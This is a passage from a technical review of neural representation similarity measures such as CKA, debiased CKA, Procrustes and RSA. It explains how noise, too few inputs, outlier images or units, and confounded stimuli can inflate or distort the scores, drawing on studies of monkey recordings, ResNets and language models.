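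Along the way, they periodically trained a logistic regression classifier to decode the task variable from the synthetic data and tested it on held-out parts of the data. For recordings that extend over time, they trained a separate classifier for each time step and averaged the accuracies. They compared this accuracy with that of the same method on the real recording.

On the frontal eye field data, noise optimised for CKA still had lower decoding accuracy than the real recording when its score was near 1, and so did noise optimised for ordinary linear regression. The regression result is partly due to the size of the dataset, which has 462 rows and 278 columns. Without regularisation or held-out data, 278 columns of pure noise explain about 60% of the variance of any target, even before optimisation. But at some regularisation strengths, optimised noise also scored high on regularised regression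 with held-out data without matching the recording's task information.

### Why no single threshold marks a good score

Cloos and colleagues looked for a pass mark, which they defined as the score at which decoding accuracy had covered 90% of the distance from chance to the real recording's accuracy. On the prefrontal data, the pass mark ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between datasets for the same measure. For an angular version of Procrustes analysis, it was above 0.5 on the prefrontal data but above 0.8 on the frontal eye field data.

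These high scores arise largely because of the order in which the synthetic data acquire the recording's principal components. During optimisation, the component with the largest variance appeared first, and smaller ones followed as the score rose. The smaller components were delayed much longer with CKA than with angular Procrustes. To test why, Cloos and colleagues built reference datasets with two components and gradually reduced the variance of the second. When the two variances were equal, the synthetic data acquired both components at about the same score. As the second component's variance shrank, CKA and linear regression reached high scores before the synthetic data contained that component.

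The formula for deleted components gives the size of this effect. A dataset that contains only the first component exactly, and nothing of the second, scores as follows:

| Variance of the second component, relative to the first | CKA | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.81 |

If the task variable lies along a second component with a tenth of the first's variance, a dataset can therefore have a CKA of 0.995 and contain nothing about the task. If the two components have equal variance, a dataset must contain some of the second to score above 0.71. The right CKA threshold depends on how the variance is spread over the components and which of them carry the task variable, neither of which can be determined from the score.

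Cloos and colleagues tested this account by replacing the recordings with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances. The synthetic data still acquired each component at almost the same score, so explaining the order requires nothing specific to neurons or to the monkeys' tasks.

Some of the optimised datasets allowed better decoding than the recordings they imitated, and the reason remains unclear. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimisation had removed noise, and tested this by deleting low-variance components from the prefrontal recording. This improved decoding only slightly, not to the level of the optimised data, so they suggest that optimisation removes noise in a more complicated way.

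Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on the optimiser as well as the measure. The pass marks therefore describe the datasets that gradient steps from random noise pass through, and other datasets with the same score could contain more or less task information. But the table above doesn't depend on any optimiser, and neither does the main conclusion, which needs only one dataset with a high score and poor decoding.

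The experiment doesn't show how often a trained model of the brain has this defect. Unlike noise, a model that learns a monkey's task is under pressure to represent the task variables. But the experiment does show that a high CKA isn't sufficient evidence that a model encodes those variables as the brain does. A direct decoding test takes comparatively little effort.

### How too few inputs produce a high score

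Unrelated noise can also score near 1 without any optimisation if there are many more units than inputs. For example, this can happen with two independent representations of the same *n* inputs, each with *d* units whose activations are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, when *d* is much larger than *n*.

In the table of inner products $XX^\top$, each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself. This is a sum of *d* squares, each averaging 1, so it is about *d*. Each entry off the diagonal is a sum of *d* products that average 0, so it fluctuates around 0 with variance *d*. The squared entries therefore add up to about

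$$n\,d^2+n^2d=nd(n+d)$$

The first term comes from the *n* diagonal entries and the second from the roughly $n^2$ others. The table for $Y$ has the same total. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the diagonal contributes $nd^2$, while the products off the diagonal have random signs and largely cancel. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

Subtracting the column means changes this only slightly. The score approaches 1 as units are added.

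*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, which tested the copy-detection method REEF, reports a CKA of 0.976 for independent Gaussian data with 200 inputs and 8,192 units. This matches the formula, which gives 8192/8392 ≈ 0.976. These sizes are plausible in practice, since REEF uses 200 inputs and large language models have thousands of units per layer.

When the two representations have different widths $d_1$ and $d_2$, the same argument gives

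$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{d_1+n}}\sqrt{\frac{d_2}{d_2+n}}$$

Both matrices must be wide for the score to approach 1. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. By this formula, the score should have risen from about 0.07 to a ceiling of about 0.71.

Unequal widths are common in neuroscience, where they can create a false ranking. Murphy and colleagues used brain scans of three people looking at 720 images. The primary visual cortex (V1) supplied 997 voxels on average, and a face-responsive region in the left hemisphere supplied 112. Pure noise of these sizes would score about 0.76 and 0.37 against a very wide network layer. Someone could easily conclude from these scores that the network resembles V1 twice as closely as it resembles the face region.

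### How large the inflation is in real layers

Real activations are not independent Gaussian numbers, and a more general result covers them. Suppose we keep both representations as they are but shuffle the rows of one, so that the inputs no longer correspond. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, gives the exact average of linear CKA over all possible shuffles:

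$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here PR is the participation ratio of each representation. To derive the formula, let $K$ and $L$ be the two centred tables, and let $\operatorname{tr}$ denote the trace, the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Averaged over shuffles, the diagonal entries contribute $\operatorname{tr}K\operatorname{tr}L/n$ to the numerator of CKA. The rows of a centred table sum to zero, so the table's off-diagonal entries sum to minus its trace. They contribute another $\operatorname{tr}K\operatorname{tr}L/(n(n-1))$, for a total of $\operatorname{tr}K\operatorname{tr}L/(n-1)$. CKA divides this by the lengths of $K$ and $L$, and each table's trace divided by its length is the square root of its participation ratio, which gives the result.

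The Gaussian case agrees with this formula. With 200 inputs and 8,192 independent units, the participation ratio is about 194.3, and 194.3/199 is again 0.976.

For trained networks, the formula implies much less inflation than the number of units suggests. If two layers each have thousands of units but a participation ratio of 10, shuffled data score only about 0.05 on 200 inputs. This fits the results for REEF, where correcting for the bias lowered the average score of unrelated language models only from 0.718 to 0.646. By comparison, independent noise with 4,096 units would have scored 0.95.

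The inflation still varies from network to network, which can distort comparisons. In one game in the ProcGen study, one image encoder's raw score was 3.44 times another's. Dividing each score by its expected value under shuffling reduced the ratio to 1.14.

### What debiased CKA repairs

Since the inflation comes from the diagonals, the natural correction is to leave them out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Debiased CKA replaces the numerator of CKA with

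$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

and makes the same replacement in the two lengths that form the denominator. The first term in the brackets adds up the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two do the work of centring, using row totals and grand totals that also exclude the diagonal. Ordinary centring would let the diagonal back in, because every row mean includes a diagonal entry. For unrelated data the whole expression averages exactly zero, so individual scores fall slightly above or below it.

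The correction removes nearly all of this bias. In the Gaussian example with 200 inputs and 8,192 units, it lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied the estimator to layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units with 25,000 inputs, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054. Without the correction, independent Gaussian data of those sizes would score about 0.04 and 0.08, so a small bias remains even when inputs greatly outnumber units.

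Murphy and colleagues showed how much the correction can change a conclusion by comparing two image classifiers with the brain scans and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Ordinary CKA was high for random data. It was also nearly as high for shuffled brain data as for correctly matched data, and with MEG, shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the matched brain scans and about zero for random data, shuffled data and matched MEG data. It also recovered a pattern from earlier work that ordinary CKA had hidden, in which early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers.

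Researchers now often use the corrected version. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), for example, reports debiased CKA as its main score and repeats the analysis with a measure based on nearest neighbours. But Murphy and colleagues noted in 2024 that uncorrected scores were still appearing in publications, five years after Kornblith and colleagues described the fix.

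### What debiased CKA leaves unrepaired

Debiasing corrects for the number of inputs but doesn't change how CKA weights the directions in a representation. The toy networks A and B, which share one of their two units, have an ordinary CKA of 0.99 and a debiased CKA of 0.98. Debiasing would also make little difference for BERT with most of its components deleted, because the missing components would barely affect the off-diagonal entries either.

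Debiasing also doesn't remove the similarity that both networks inherit from their inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* compared seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, on 200 questions. Their debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average was still 0.46, so training accounts only for the difference between the two averages. REEF's published rule of thumb treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, and the untrained models' average was close to that threshold.

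Debiased CKA can also be too low when researchers record only a few units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual correction for a limited number of inputs doesn't correct for a limited number of neurons. Suppose two brain areas represent the inputs identically, the full populations have a participation ratio of 100, and an experiment records 50 cells from each area. Sampling so few cells adds random variation to both tables, which increases their norms but not their agreement, so the score is roughly 1/3 instead of 1. Adding more inputs doesn't help. Researchers can record more cells or use the paper's proposed estimator, which corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons.

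Debiasing doesn't remove the influence of a real outlier. Suppose one input has enormous activations in both networks. The estimator discards that input's inner product with itself, which is the largest number in each table, but keeps its inner products with all the other inputs, and these also grow with the outlier's size. As the outlier moves further away, debiased CKA approaches a single correlation across the remaining inputs, between their activations along the outlier's direction in the first network and their activations along its direction in the second. As long as the other inputs vary along those directions, the rest of both representations stops affecting the score.

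Two outliers can make debiased CKA as misleading as ordinary CKA. If two unrelated layers have 10,000 inputs and participation ratios of 25, moving the same two inputs by a hundred typical activation lengths in both layers, along a direction that each layer wasn't using, raises debiased CKA from about 0 to 0.98. This happens because the inner product between the two outliers is off the diagonal, so the estimator includes it. Training can also produce this effect, since Davari and colleagues were using the debiased estimator when their manipulated classifier displaced part of one class.

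## Outlier inputs and outlier dimensions in ordinary networks

Two inputs with enormous activations can push even debiased CKA close to 1. In the calculation that showed this, the inputs were moved by hand, but ordinary training also produces outliers. In large image classifiers, a small group of images can have far larger activations than the rest, and in language models, a few units can take far larger values than the others. These outliers affect similarity scores even in networks that nobody has manipulated.

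### Blocks of similar layers

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) first described the block structure that Davari and colleagues later erased by optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, this block appeared in the CKA map as a square of high scores. Wide networks without skip connections had such squares too.

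Whether a block appeared depended on the network's size relative to its training data. Networks too narrow to have a block when trained on all of CIFAR-10 developed one when trained on less of it. Networks trained from different random seeds all had a block, but its size and position varied. Nguyen and colleagues used the estimator behind debiased CKA, so a shortage of inputs doesn't explain the high scores.

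Inside a block, the first principal component carried most of the variance of each layer. When the first component dominates both layers, CKA is approximately the squared correlation between those components. Nguyen and colleagues plotted this squared correlation for every pair of layers and saw a similar square pattern. When they removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared.

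### The images behind the blocks

The same researchers looked for the source of that component in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) by measuring how far each test image's activations extended along it. In a 164-layer ResNet, the images fell into two groups. Most had small values, but a few, which the researchers called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images dominated throughout the block, which explains why its layers had similar first components. In networks without a block, the values formed a single group, and the images with the largest values differed from layer to layer.

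The dominant images looked alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon's lymph node scans, the shared features included clear pink backgrounds and large dark spots.

To test whether the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues replaced whole images with the colour of their top left pixel. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs with blue backgrounds did, while solid white images had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

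They also left the dominant images out of the comparison without changing the networks. Removing the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% (about 100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough. Removing the dominant images also eliminated the weaker blocks that appeared under CKA with an RBF or cosine kernel.

The layers in a block have something in common besides the dominant images. In the 2020 study, Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of trained networks one at a time and found that some layers inside a block could be removed with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that the layers are partly redundant, as their high CKA implies. But their CKA drops when the few dominant images are left out, even though the layers have not changed.

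### Why the blocks differ between training runs

Every large network had a block, but the representations inside it were very different from one run to the next. Representations in layers outside the blocks, and in networks without blocks, were reasonably similar across runs.

A small calculation shows how different dominant images can cause this. Suppose that 10% of the test images have blue backgrounds and dominate every layer in one network's block, while another 10% have white backgrounds and dominate the other network's block. If the dominant activations are very large and all point in the same direction, CKA within either network is about 1, as it was when the same points moved far in two layers. Between the networks, it is the squared correlation between membership of the blue group and membership of the white group. For groups that make up fractions *f* and *g* of the images and don't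 overlap, this is

$$\frac{fg}{(1-f)(1-g)}=\frac{0.01}{0.81}\approx0.01$$

The score would be this low even if the two networks represented the other 80% of the images identically. Outlier inputs can therefore raise scores within a network and lower them between networks.

The dominant images also change during training. Nguyen and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet over 300 epochs. The outline of its block was visible after the first epoch and changed little after the twentieth, but the dominant images kept changing. For much of the first half of training, the representations inside the block had a low CKA with those of the finished network. Someone comparing two checkpoints could conclude that what the network had learned changed a lot, when the difference may be mostly in which images dominate.

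Large networks don't need dominant images to perform well. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty whenever a layer's first component carried more than 20% of its variance. The penalty removed the block without reducing accuracy, and slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and when training data were scarce. Randomly varying the colours of the training images, starting from a pretrained network or using smaller batches also weakened the blocks. The penalty and pretraining made representations more similar across runs, as expected from the calculation.

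Nguyen and colleagues warn that such interventions may have other effects, so they can't attribute the gains in accuracy to the loss of the block. They mostly studied large networks trained on small datasets and leave open whether large language models, which train on far more varied data, behave the same way.

### Outlier units in language models

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied the cosine similarity between two tokens' activation vectors in the same layer of a language model. Earlier work had found that in GPT-2's last layer, any two words are almost perfectly similar by this measure.

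The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum with one term per unit, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, so we can calculate how much each unit contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet, which all have 768 units per layer. For comparison they used GloVe, an older method with 300 units that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The table shows each unit's share of the average cosine similarity.

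| Model and layer | Largest unit | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 13% | 8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 26% | 2% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GloVe | 11% | 10% | 10% |

If all 768 units contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13%.

These outlier dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions, responded most strongly to full stops and to the first token in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The first token therefore resembles a dominant datapoint. In these models, the extreme values often lie where an outlier input (an unusual row of the activation matrix) crosses an outlier dimension (an unusual column).

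### What carries over to CKA

The shares in the table don't apply directly to CKA, which first subtracts each unit's mean and so depends on how much the unit varies. One unit in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the other units averaged about −0.08. A unit that output 180 for every token would make all tokens look alike by cosine similarity but would have no effect on CKA.

Timkey and van Schijndel's appendix gives better evidence on this point. It repeats the analysis with the Euclidean distance between tokens, which a constant offset doesn't affect either. They removed the three units with the largest variance from GPT-2 and compared distances across the remaining 765 with the original distances. In layers 3 to 10, the remaining units explained at most 26% of the variation in the original distances, and in layer 9 they explained 0.2%. BERT was much less affected when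 they removed one unit. Its distances barely changed in most layers, although in layer 11 the remaining units explained only 43% of the variation. The appendix's numbers for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to those for cosine similarity, which looks like a copying error, so only the results for GPT-2 and BERT are informative.

Centred inner products are determined by squared distances, so a few units probably also dominate CKA in GPT-2's middle layers. An example with the same number of units shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that two representations share one unit with a variance of 100, and that each has 767 other units with a variance of 1 that are all independent of one another. The only nonzero covariance between the representations is that of the shared unit, so

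$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+767}=\frac{10000}{10767}\approx0.93$$

The shared unit carries 100 of the total variance of 867, or less than 12%. The two representations have little in common, whether measured by units or by variance.

Standardising the units means subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every unit has a variance of 1. The score then becomes 1/768, or about 0.001. These values assume an unlimited number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, ordinary CKA would give about 0.07 after standardising, and debiased CKA would remove the excess over 0.001.

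The score depends steeply on the variance of the shared unit:

| Variance of the shared unit | Share of total variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.12 |
| 28 | 3.5% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 11.5% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 56.6% | 0.999 |

A unit with a variance of 28 has a standard deviation only about five times that of the other units, which is enough to bring the score to one half.

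An outlier unit can also lower the score, as multiplying one of 100 equal units by 10 did in an earlier example. Standardising undoes that rescaling and restores the score to 1.

### Newer language models

Outliers persist in newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured how many principal components account for a given share of the variance in each layer of 25 language models. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, this number collapsed in the middle layers, where very few components accounted for 95% of the variance. The collapse coincided with unusually large activations in some units. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers, while those in Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40. Llama, Gemma, OLMo-2 and BERT had no such collapse.

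The collapse affects CKA more than the 8,000 does, because a large constant would have no effect. In some models, CKA therefore depends almost entirely on a few directions, while most of the information a probe can read is in other directions. A linear classifier could still identify grammatical features such as tense and number at nearly every depth, with about 0.9 accuracy or higher for English.

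Whether an outlier appears can depend on which tokens a researcher includes. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme values in a few fixed units, on start tokens and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These values emerged in early layers, persisted through the middle ones and diminished towards the end of the network. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that three Gemma models had such values only when the text began with the start-of-sequence token. In LLaMA2, by contrast, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding this token did not change where the extreme values appeared. Li and Subramani measured activations at word positions in sentences, so their low figure for Llama-3-8B doesn't rule out larger values on a start token.

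Shared outliers like these could raise the CKA between unrelated language models. Suppose two layers each have 1,536 units, all but one of which are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of 3. The remaining unit in each layer outputs 300 for the same 1% of tokens, such as those that open a text, and 0 for the rest. CKA between the layers is then about 0.86. If that unit outputs 8,000 instead of 300, CKA is above 0.999. The same tokens would dominate in both models, unlike in the image classifiers, where the dominant inputs differed from run to run and lowered the score between networks.

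No published study seems to measure how much CKA between real language models changes when single outlier units are removed. The closest evidence is in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares each layer of LLaMA2 chat models with its neighbours. Average CKA closely followed the agreement between the layers' top three principal components, and both dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12. The relationship disappeared when the comparison used the top ten components. CKA therefore mostly measured three directions, in models with thousands of units. But a principal component usually combines many units, so this result doesn't show that outlier units were the cause.

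Some researchers now remove outliers as a precaution. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2's activations on clean text with those on text containing typos, replaced words or shuffled tokens. Before computing CKA, they dropped the five units with the highest variance on the clean text. Their layer-by-layer scores are for the trimmed activations, so the scores don't show how much difference the five units would have made.

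### What standardising fixes and what it can break

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation against human judgments, using four datasets in which people had rated the similarity of 4,577 pairs of words. They checked how closely the ranking of pairs by each model's cosine similarities matched the human ranking. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer of every model, except in the early layers of BERT. Earlier studies had suggested that the last layers of language models lose general information about word meaning, but after standardisation the similarities from these layers matched the human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better.

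Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation helped most models, but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three units still drove the differences in similarity. CKA's centring also only subtracts the mean, so it can't be expected to solve the problem.

Correcting for outlier units doesn't always change similarity rankings much. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared cosine similarities for noun compounds before and after standardisation in several models. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.86 and 0.98 in every case except LLaMA2 on neutral English sentences, where it was 0.65.

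Standardisation also has a drawback when applied to CKA, because it gives units that carry almost nothing the same weight as the others. Suppose two networks share 50 units with a variance of 1, and each also has 718 nearly idle units with independent noise of variance 0.0001. CKA is almost exactly 1 before standardising and 50/768, or about 0.07, afterwards. The unstandardised score better describes what the networks share, because the noise has a hundredth of the signal's standard deviation.

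Another drawback of standardising is that the result depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a representation normally leaves CKA unchanged, but it can change standardised CKA. Take two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1. Standardising gives both a variance of 1. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new unit has a variance of 50.5, and the correlation between them is 0.98. Standardising then leaves one direction with 99% of the variance. The correction therefore works for outlier units but not for outlier directions spread over many units.

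Language models seem to have outliers of the first kind. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the extreme values tended to stay in the same numbered unit from layer to layer, which skip connections make possible. The dominant images in ResNets may be different. If a blue background activates many units at once, those units remain highly correlated after standardisation and still determine the score. Nguyen and colleagues showed that removing either the images or the first principal component solves the problem in ResNets.

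### Artefact or part of the computation

Removing outliers is easy to justify if the network doesn't use them. Timkey and van Schijndel checked this by setting one unit at a time to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities for the next or missing word changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the units that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between a unit's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller.

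Outlier units often affected the predictions more than ordinary units did, but much less than their share of the cosine similarity would suggest. The test missed part of their influence, because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed units using the scale and bias that layer normalisation applies after dividing all of a token's activations by their overall spread. An outlier increases that spread and so shrinks every other unit's activation, and zeroing the outlier afterwards doesn't undo this.

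Later work argues that outliers do something useful. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked the size of outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied last-layer units that take extreme values for most inputs and traced them to a simple heuristic of predicting frequent words by default. When a frequent word would be wrong, the model's other units counteract this heuristic. Many different models developed this mechanism.

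The evidence for start tokens is less direct. All the Gemma models predicted text worse when researchers left out the token that marks the beginning of the text. But leaving it out changes the model's input as well as its outliers, so the result doesn't show that the large activations themselves are responsible.

Even if a network uses an outlier, the outlier can have too much influence on the score. If two models both predict frequent words by default, a CKA dominated by the corresponding units correctly reflects that similarity, but it doesn't show that the models also agree on the hundreds of other units that carry grammar and meaning. Similarly, a preference for blue backgrounds is a real property of a network, but it shouldn't determine how similar two networks are on every other image.

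Computing the score with and without the outliers is therefore more informative than choosing one version. If CKA is 0.93 with all units and 0.001 after standardising, as in the example above, the high score depends on a few units, and the researcher can examine what those units do. If the two scores are close, outlier units are probably not responsible. Researchers can make the same comparison for inputs by recomputing CKA without the 1% or 10% that extend furthest along the first principal component.

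## Whether other similarity measures can be fooled in the same way

Leaving out the outliers fixes one of CKA's problems, but a researcher might prefer a score that doesn't have that problem to begin with. The usual alternatives are Procrustes analysis, RSA, regression and CKA with a nonlinear kernel. Each avoids some of linear CKA's failures but has others of its own.

### How much a small component counts

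The closest relative of CKA is normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the angle that Procrustes analysis measures. Both scores start from $X^\top Y$, the inner products between one network's units and the other's:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}\qquad \mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values.

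When noise of equal variance replaces the *k*-th principal component of a dataset, CKA falls in proportion to the square of that component's variance, as explained earlier. Cloos and colleagues derived the matching result for Bures similarity. In the coordinates of the principal components, $X^\top Y$ is nearly diagonal, with the variance $\lambda_i$ (times a constant) for each intact component and almost nothing for the damaged one. The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive entries are the entries themselves, so Bures similarity adds the variances where CKA adds their squares:

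$$ \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The score lost is therefore proportional to the variance itself, and the monkey recordings closely matched this prediction too.

Many papers report an angular Procrustes score instead, which is $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$. Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 30 and ten with a variance of 1:

| What the noise replaces | Share of variance | CKA | Bures similarity | Angular Procrustes |
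|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 2.5% | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.86 |
| All ten small components | 25% | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| The large component | 75% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The arccosine is very steep near 1, so the angular score drops by 0.14 when only 2.5% of the variance changes. Taking the angle of CKA makes it a little more sensitive for the same reason. With all ten small components replaced, the angular version of CKA gives 0.91 instead of 0.99.

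### Which pairs of scores can occur together

Cloos and colleagues also mapped how far two scores can disagree. They fixed a reference dataset, chose a target value for each of two measures, and optimised a matrix of noise to minimise

$$|\mathrm{score}_A-\mathrm{target}_A|+|\mathrm{score}_B-\mathrm{target}_B|$$

They repeated this for a grid of targets and recorded every pair of scores the optimisation passed through. The paths would fill the whole square from 0 to 1 on each axis if the two measures were independent, and would lie on a curve if one measure determined the other.

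Every dataset found with a high angular Procrustes score also had a high CKA, but many with a high CKA had a low Procrustes score. Unregularised linear regression behaved like CKA: a Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a regression score above 0.9, but a regression score of 0.9 could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Scores from regression with a penalty on large weights, tested on held-out experimental conditions, were nearly independent of Procrustes scores.

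This map covers one dataset, the recordings from the monkeys' frontal eye field, and the method finds only pairs that gradient steps can reach. A high Procrustes score does not guarantee a high CKA score in general. If a layer has a participation ratio of 1,000, adding one ignored unit whose noise has 2.5% of the layer's total variance gives an angular Procrustes score of 0.90 but a CKA of 0.78. With a participation ratio of 10,000, the Procrustes score is the same and CKA is 0.37. The frontal eye field data has 278 columns, so its participation ratio can't exceed 278, and at that value the same noise would leave CKA at 0.92. The rule that high Procrustes means high CKA probably holds for most recordings and trained layers, because their variance lies in few directions.

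### The earlier edits, scored by other measures

The examples from earlier sections show where Procrustes and regression improve on CKA. The table assumes many inputs, and its last two rows also assume a participation ratio of 25. "First" means the original representation and "second" the altered one, except in the second row, which compares two separate networks.

| Comparison | CKA | Bures similarity | $R^2$, predicting first from second | $R^2$, predicting second from first |
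|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small components replaced with noise | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 768 units each, sharing only one unit with a variance of 100 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One of 100 equal units multiplied by 10 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One of 10,000 points moved by 100 typical lengths | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ignored unit added, with noise equal to the total variance | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

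In the first two rows the representations share one large direction and little else, and only CKA is close to 1. In the other three, a network can compute exactly the same outputs before and after the change. Bures similarity falls much less than CKA there, but it still falls. If the moved points go far enough, it tends to

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_{\text{moved}}\|}{\sqrt V}$$

where *f* is the moved fraction, $\bar x_{\text{moved}}$ the mean of the moved points and $V$ the total variance. This follows from the derivation of CKA's limit, because the altered copy has only one singular value left. For a typical single point in 10,000 the limit is 0.01. For the class in ten whose mean has a squared length of half of $V$, it is 0.24, slightly below CKA's limit of 0.28.

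Such edits can fool Procrustes too. Like CKA and the Euclidean form of RSA, it depends only on the two input-by-input tables of inner products. Braun and colleagues showed that a linear network can have almost any such table and still compute the same function, so if one of these scores fails to detect a network's task structure, the others will too.

### Confounded stimuli and RSA

Two networks can also have similar tables because different features occur together in the stimuli, as ships and blue backgrounds did in an earlier example.

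Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one image classifier, a VGG-16, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and others on copies in which the location of a single coloured pixel indicated the category. The networks trained on the altered copies learned to rely on the pixel, labelling images perfectly when it was there and doing little better than chance when it wasn't. The ordinary network ignored it.

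The researchers controlled the similarity score by choosing where to place the pixel. When the distances between its ten locations matched the distances between the ten classes in the ordinary network, RSA between the two networks' last convolutional layers was about as high as between two ordinary networks. When the distances between locations were unrelated or inversely related to the class distances, RSA was much lower. It was also low for all the pixel networks on images without the pixel.

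They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch matched the RSA score of a network pretrained on a million photographs and fine-tuned on the images shown to the monkeys. Again, the researchers had chosen the patch locations to match the distances in the monkeys' brain activity, and the monkeys had never seen the patches.

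Real confounds are unlikely to match a brain so precisely, so Dujmović and colleagues also ran a test with a weaker assumption. They took a set of images that also has human brain recordings and placed the pixel according to the category tree alone. The pixel locations for animate things were close to one another and far from those for inanimate things, and the locations for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained on these images had as high an RSA score with human IT as a network trained on the natural images. Random pixel locations gave a significantly lower score. In a real dataset, colour, texture and shape could all follow the same tree, since cats resemble dogs more than ships in all three.

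This is the most worrying of their results, although it doesn't show that any published score arose this way. They acknowledge that the responsible confound is hard to find in a natural dataset. They also point out that if we define a representation as only the relations among its states, two systems with matching tables do represent the stimuli alike. Even under that definition, the match can disappear when the stimuli change.

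The researchers say that regression methods have the same weakness as RSA. Holding out some of the data doesn't help when the confound is present in every image. *Dogs aren’t Cars* makes a related criticism of CKA, which mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual stimuli. When the stimuli span many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score. Testing on images in which the suspected features vary separately would help with every measure.

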